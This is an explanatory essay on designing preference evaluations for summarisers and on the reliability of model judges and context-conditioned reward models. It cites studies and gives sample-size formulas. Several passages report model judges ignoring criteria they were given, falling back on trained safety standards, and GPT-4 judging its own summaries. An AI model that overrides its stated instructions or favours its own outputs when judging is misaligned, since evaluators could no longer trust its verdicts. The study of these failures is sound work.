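*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what happens when evaluators replace one model judge with another, shows how to fix a plan in advance. Before each of six stages, the researchers froze the settings, prompts and analysis code and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files so that any later edit could be detected. They later made seventeen amendments and listed them all, which is an acceptable way to change a fixed plan because readers can see what changed.

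### A design for a news-monitoring team

Suppose six people scan the news for events that their organisation may have to respond to, and they want to buy one of two summarisers. They should base the choice on raters' answers to the question of which summariser is better for this job. Answers to the other questions help explain the result.

| Role | Question |
|---|---|
| Decides the purchase | "You must decide whether this event needs a response today. Which summary would help you more?" |
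| Shows whether stating the use matters | "Which summary do you prefer?" |
| Helps explain the choice | "Which summary leaves out fewer important facts?" |
| Helps explain the choice | "Which summary contains fewer unnecessary details?" |

Before the raters answer, the team writes down how it will choose a model. It will buy A if A wins significantly more than half of the comparisons on the first question, B if B does, and the cheaper model otherwise.

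The team then collects 200 recent articles of the kind it reads. Each summariser writes one summary per article, using the length limit and prompt it would have in daily use, including any mention of news monitoring. The team saves these summaries so that raters see the same ones whichever question they are asked.

Two people read each article in full, so that they can spot omissions, and then judge its summaries. One of them, chosen at random, answers the question about the job first, and the other starts with the general question. Both have the same information, so a difference between their first answers can come only from the question or from chance. Which summary appears on the left is also random.

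A week later, the same people answer the first question again for a sample of 40 articles, and a reworded version of it for another 40. These repeats show how many choices change when the question's meaning stays the same. Repeating only 5% of the articles, or ten, would take less work, but if the true rate of change were 30%, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points, compared with about 14 for 40 articles.

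If each article takes six to eight minutes, as it did for the proofreaders, each team member would spend seven to nine hours on their share of the 400 main judgements and about three more on the 160 repeat judgements. Another advantage of using the six team members as raters is that they are the only readers who matter here, although they would be a poor sample of readers in general.

The report should give a win rate and margin of error for each question, and say how many choices changed on the repeats. An average over the questions would be misleading. For example, StableLM's win rates against GPT-4 average 29% across the four questions, even though it won easily on one of them.

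If the result is close and the choice matters, the team can follow up with a performance test. Some members work from A's summaries and others from B's, and someone who has read the full articles counts the events each group missed.

### Should the overall verdict come first?

In the speech study, the software locked each listener's overall choice before showing the criterion questions. The researchers wanted to record an immediate judgement and to stop listeners from adjusting it to fit their later answers. Malaviya and colleagues used the opposite order when raters had information about the user. Raters first checked whether each response met the user's requirements, then gave an overall preference.

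Both orders are reasonable, but they measure different things. Someone who has just checked ten requirements gives a more considered verdict than an ordinary user would, and probably gives more weight to those requirements. Asking the overall question first keeps the later questions from influencing that answer, but the answer can then influence the later ones, so part of the 86.1% accuracy could come from listeners favouring the recording they had already chosen. An evaluator can measure the effect of order by giving half the raters each one.

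In the news team's design, each person starts with one of the two questions that matter most, because earlier questions can influence every answer but the first. The software should lock the first answer and then show the remaining questions one at a time, in random order.

Separate questions may also reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has model judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason. It is hard to say whether models or people are more prone to the effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, the models' average halo score was 0.26, and trained human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed on their own. When the researchers put people and models on one common scale, the same human raters scored 0.36 to 0.59 and the comparison reversed.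 The researchers concluded that their original comparison could not be interpreted, a failure that was visible because they had registered the comparison in advance.

### How many comparisons are enough?

The number of comparisons depends on whether the evaluator wants to detect a change between questions or to show which model wins under each. For a change between win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, using separate sets of articles, the number needed per question is

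$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change that is really there, known as 80% power. To show that a single win rate differs from 50% by *δ*, the evaluator can use Lee's approximation, with 80% power in place of 90%:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} = \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

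(The second 1.96 is 2.8² × 0.25 and matches the first only by coincidence.) Here are the numbers for the two reversals that Shaib and colleagues reported, assuming the true win rates were the ones they observed.

| StableLM's opponent | Detect the change | Show who wins overall | Show who wins on the other question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5, 54% to 47% | 800 per question | 1,225 | 2,180 |
| GPT-4, 21% to 69% | 13 per question | 23 | 54 |

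With 800 independent comparisons per question, an evaluator could probably detect that the world-events instruction had moved choices towards FlanT5. Confirming a reversal takes far more comparisons, because one win rate has to be clearly above 50% and the other clearly below it. At the proofreaders' rate of $325 per 100 articles, 2,180 articles would cost about $7,000. Few buyers should pay that to separate two models their readers like almost equally. For the large reversal, though, the study's 100 articles were plenty, and about 50 might have been enough.

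Pairing reduces the number needed to detect a change. If raters judge the same articles under both questions, and *d* is the share of articles on which the choice changes, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-(p_1-p_2)^2}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Medical researchers use this formula to plan studies that give two tests to the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, *d* lies between |*p*₁ − *p*₂| and *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂. For a change from 54% to 47%, *d* is between 7% and about 50%. It reaches the upper limit when a rater's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to the other.

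| Choices that change | Articles needed to detect 54% to 47% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 160 |
| 20% | 320 |
| 32% | 510 |
| 50% | 800 |

The first row is probably too optimistic. When people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, about 32% of their choices changed, even though the question was the same. If news raters are no more consistent than that, pairing reduces the number of articles needed by only about a third. This doesn't affect the figures of 1,225 and 2,180, because each concerns a single question.

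The matching significance test is McNemar's, which uses only the articles where the choice changed and tests whether the changes went mostly one way. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions. The standard version has slightly more power than the "mid-*p*" version, and the traditional exact test has considerably less than either. An evaluator who uses the exact test therefore needs more articles than the table gives.

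With 200 first answers per question, the news team has an 80% chance of detecting a preference of about 60% to 40%, or a change of about 14 points between the two questions when neither model is far ahead. If a smaller advantage would still justify paying more, the team needs more articles. Adding raters per article helps less, because people judging the same two summaries tend to agree.

Ranking many systems requires larger samples. In the speech study, the order of five or seven systems became stable with 100 to 200 listeners and about 1,000 sentences, where "stable" meant a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results. Systems with nearly equal scores could still swap places.

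### Testing automatic metrics one question at a time

Few teams can repeat such an evaluation for every new model, so many use an automatic metric instead. Shaib and colleagues checked whether four such metrics produced the same winner as human raters across 36 combinations of three model pairs, three news collections and four questions. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in the two texts. G-Eval uses a GPT model to score a summary. The fourth metric was GPT-4 acting as a rater, with the same four instructions as the proofreaders.

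| Method | Same winner as people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 28 of 36 | 78% |
| GPT-4 as rater | 28 of 36 | 78% |
| BERTScore | 20 of 36 | 56% |
| G-Eval | 16 of 36 | 44% |

The paper concludes that all four predict preferences better than chance, but G-Eval's 44% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a result at least 6 points from 50% about 62% of the time, so the results don't show that G-Eval is worse than guessing or that BERTScore, at 56%, is better.

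ROUGE-1 scored much higher, at 78%, but it doesn't take the question into account. It compares a summary with the reference, so for a given pair of models and collection it gives the same winner under all four questions. On CNN/Daily Mail, where the raters' preferred model changed with the question in two of the three pairs, such a metric can match at most nine of the 12 human results. If the winners never changed in the other two collections, it could still match 33 of 36, or 92%, without predicting a single reversal. ROUGE-1 also made only nine separate predictions, one for each pair of models in each collection. Coin tosses would get at least seven of nine right, the equivalent of 78%, about 9% of the time.

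GPT-4 received the question, but it was also judging its own summaries. People preferred GPT-4's summaries in seven of its eight CNN/Daily Mail comparisons, so a rater that always chose GPT-4 would have been 88% accurate on those comparisons. Malaviya and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the two competing models off the panel of judges. The paper on summaries doesn't report accuracy separately for each question, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 switched its preference to StableLM when asked about main details, as the proofreaders did.

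The measure also ignores the size of a preference. In the paper's example, a metric that predicts a 79% win rate counts as correct when people prefer the model only 51% of the time. An evaluator should instead report accuracy for each question, leave out near-ties in the human results, and count how many of the reversals in human preference the metric reproduces. For the news team, this means checking a metric against the human answers to the question about the job, not just against general preferences.

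### Do model judges follow a changed criterion?

Recent tests suggest that model judges respond to a new criterion, but less reliably than people trained to apply it. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had nine doctoral students compare pairs of responses to questions about images, one criterion at a time. They kept 425 response pairs, and in 315 of them different criteria favoured different responses. For example, one response might be more logical while the other contained fewer invented details. The researchers selected for such conflicts, so the dataset doesn't show how common they are.

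For each conflict between two criteria, a model judge succeeded only if it chose the right response under both. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a judge that chose the same response under both criteria would never succeed. Of the 25 models, GPT-4o did best on open-ended tasks, matching people in 45% of conflicts, and o4-mini did best on reasoning tasks, matching them in 66%.

The judges may be ignoring the criterion or making mistakes. On open-ended tasks, o4-mini was right about 70% of the time on single criteria. If its errors were unrelated, it would match about 49% of conflicts, and it matched 43%. Most of its failures therefore look like ordinary errors, though it may also have a small tendency to stick with one response. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by discarding pairs on which three strong models agreed overall, and they kept human labels only where the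 students largely agreed. Newer models may do better.

The problem is clearer when a new criterion conflicts with a model's training. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe under different definitions. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral questions on sensitive topics unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm. On a set of prompts in four languages, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these definitions, but they changed only about 5%. With the researchers' ordinary definition, the models were about as accurate as with no definition, so an evaluator who tested only that definition would not have noticed that the models were ignoring it.

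The judges evidently understood the definitions. When the researchers called the two categories "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most also did well when applying an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. Words such as "unsafe" seem to make the judges fall back on a standard learned in training, and "better summary" might do the same, although the researchers didn't test summaries. They also didn't ask people to apply the altered definitions. The correct answers came from human labels for each request's topic and severity, so the study can't show how many verdicts people would have changed.

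High agreement between judges doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited the material put before seven judges. Some edits should have changed the verdict and others should not have. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they should have, but only 0.319 for changing it when they should have. They often missed edits that stated a claim with more commitment. A judge that rarely changes its verdict will look reliable in a test that only repeats the same question.

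Evaluators can also check whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own criterion scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that those scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. An evaluator who gave DeepSeek-R1-32B a list of criteria but used only its overall verdict would mostly be measuring something other than those criteria.

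The judge's instructions and version also need to stay fixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten models in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* and found that detailed prompts could make a judge 28.9 percentage points less lenient when marking answers right or wrong. Switching to another model could change leniency by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much, so these choices matter most when an evaluator compares scores from different studies.

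*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends keeping a fixed set of examples and running any new judge on them first. If every score has moved by the same amount, the evaluator can correct for it. If the ranking of the examples has changed, the evaluator has to rescore everything. If the new judge no longer separates good examples from bad, the evaluator shouldn't use it. The news team's 200 articles could serve as such a set, with a separate check for each question.

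### Reward models that take the context as input

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't rank one summary higher for news monitoring and another higher for a detailed briefing. A context-conditioned reward model also takes a statement of the purpose or criterion as input. *RewardAnything* (2025) writes its score as *S*(*P*, *Q*, *X*), where *P* is the stated principle, *Q* the prompt and *X* the response. Changing only *P* can reverse the order of two responses.

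Pitis and colleagues split the possible error of such a model into two parts. Let Δ_c be the true difference in value between two responses in context *c*, and let a hat mark the model's estimate. If the model assumes context *ĉ*, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context, and the second is the error added by assuming the wrong context. Stating the context removes the second term only if the model uses it.

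The preference-reversal data test whether a model uses the context, which is either a criterion, such as "considers the economic impact", or a scenario describing why the user is asking. The better response changes with the context, so a model that ignores the context scores about 50%.

| Correct choices | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
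| The same model after training on such data | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| People (100 examples) | – | 97% | 95% |

Untrained models followed an explicit criterion much better than one they had to infer from a scenario, while people managed both. Instructions for a model judge should therefore probably state the criterion as well as describe the reader. The trained model's scores overstate its ability, though, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training examples and the test, which were designed to be easy to judge once the context was known.

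A harder test asked the models to give higher ratings to bad responses. A model that followed the instruction would disagree with Chatbot Arena's voters nearly every time. Agreement with voters fell only from 77% to 72% for UltraRM, a reward model not trained to use context. It fell from 72% to 39% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 77% to 52% for the model trained to use context, so even these two often rated responses as they would have without the instruction.

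Guessing the context afterwards is a poor substitute for recording it. When GPT-4 made up a plausible context for each Arena vote, the trained model's agreement with voters rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Agreement reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had seen which response the voter chose, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the voter's choice to the model.

Tests without conflicts can make these models look better than they are. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity or including key information. They tested it on 487 human-labelled comparisons in a benchmark called PrincipleBench. It chose the right response 91.6% of the time, but an ordinary reward model that was not given the principle did so 89.5% of the time. That gap is only about one standard error if the results are independent.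 As with ROUGE-1, ignoring the question lowers accuracy only slightly when the same response usually wins whatever the question.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) also examines true reversals, using current models. Its benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the user's request, a remembered preference and four possible replies stay the same, but the preference should guide the reply in only one situation. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market. The user has enough credit for it in one situation, but only enough for coffee from a self-service urn in the other.

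Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing suitable replies in both situations for 66% of the pairs. Six of the other seven models scored 54% to 60%, and Grok 4.6 scored 24%. When the researchers removed the description of the situation, the models' choices in the two situations differed by about zero, so the models had been using the description. A stricter instruction reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse of the preference from 11.5% of cases to 3.6%, but it also made most models less likely to use the preference when they should.

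The models did far worse when they had to write the reply themselves. A model judge found both replies suitable in only 4% to 18% of the pairs that could be scored. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the list, but in its own reply it told the user to skip the urn and find another shop. *PairPref* tests assistants, not reward models, whose job is closer to choosing from the list. A developer who trains a summariser with a context-conditioned reward model therefore has to test whether the reward model changes its choice when people do, and then whether the summariser's own texts suit the stated use.
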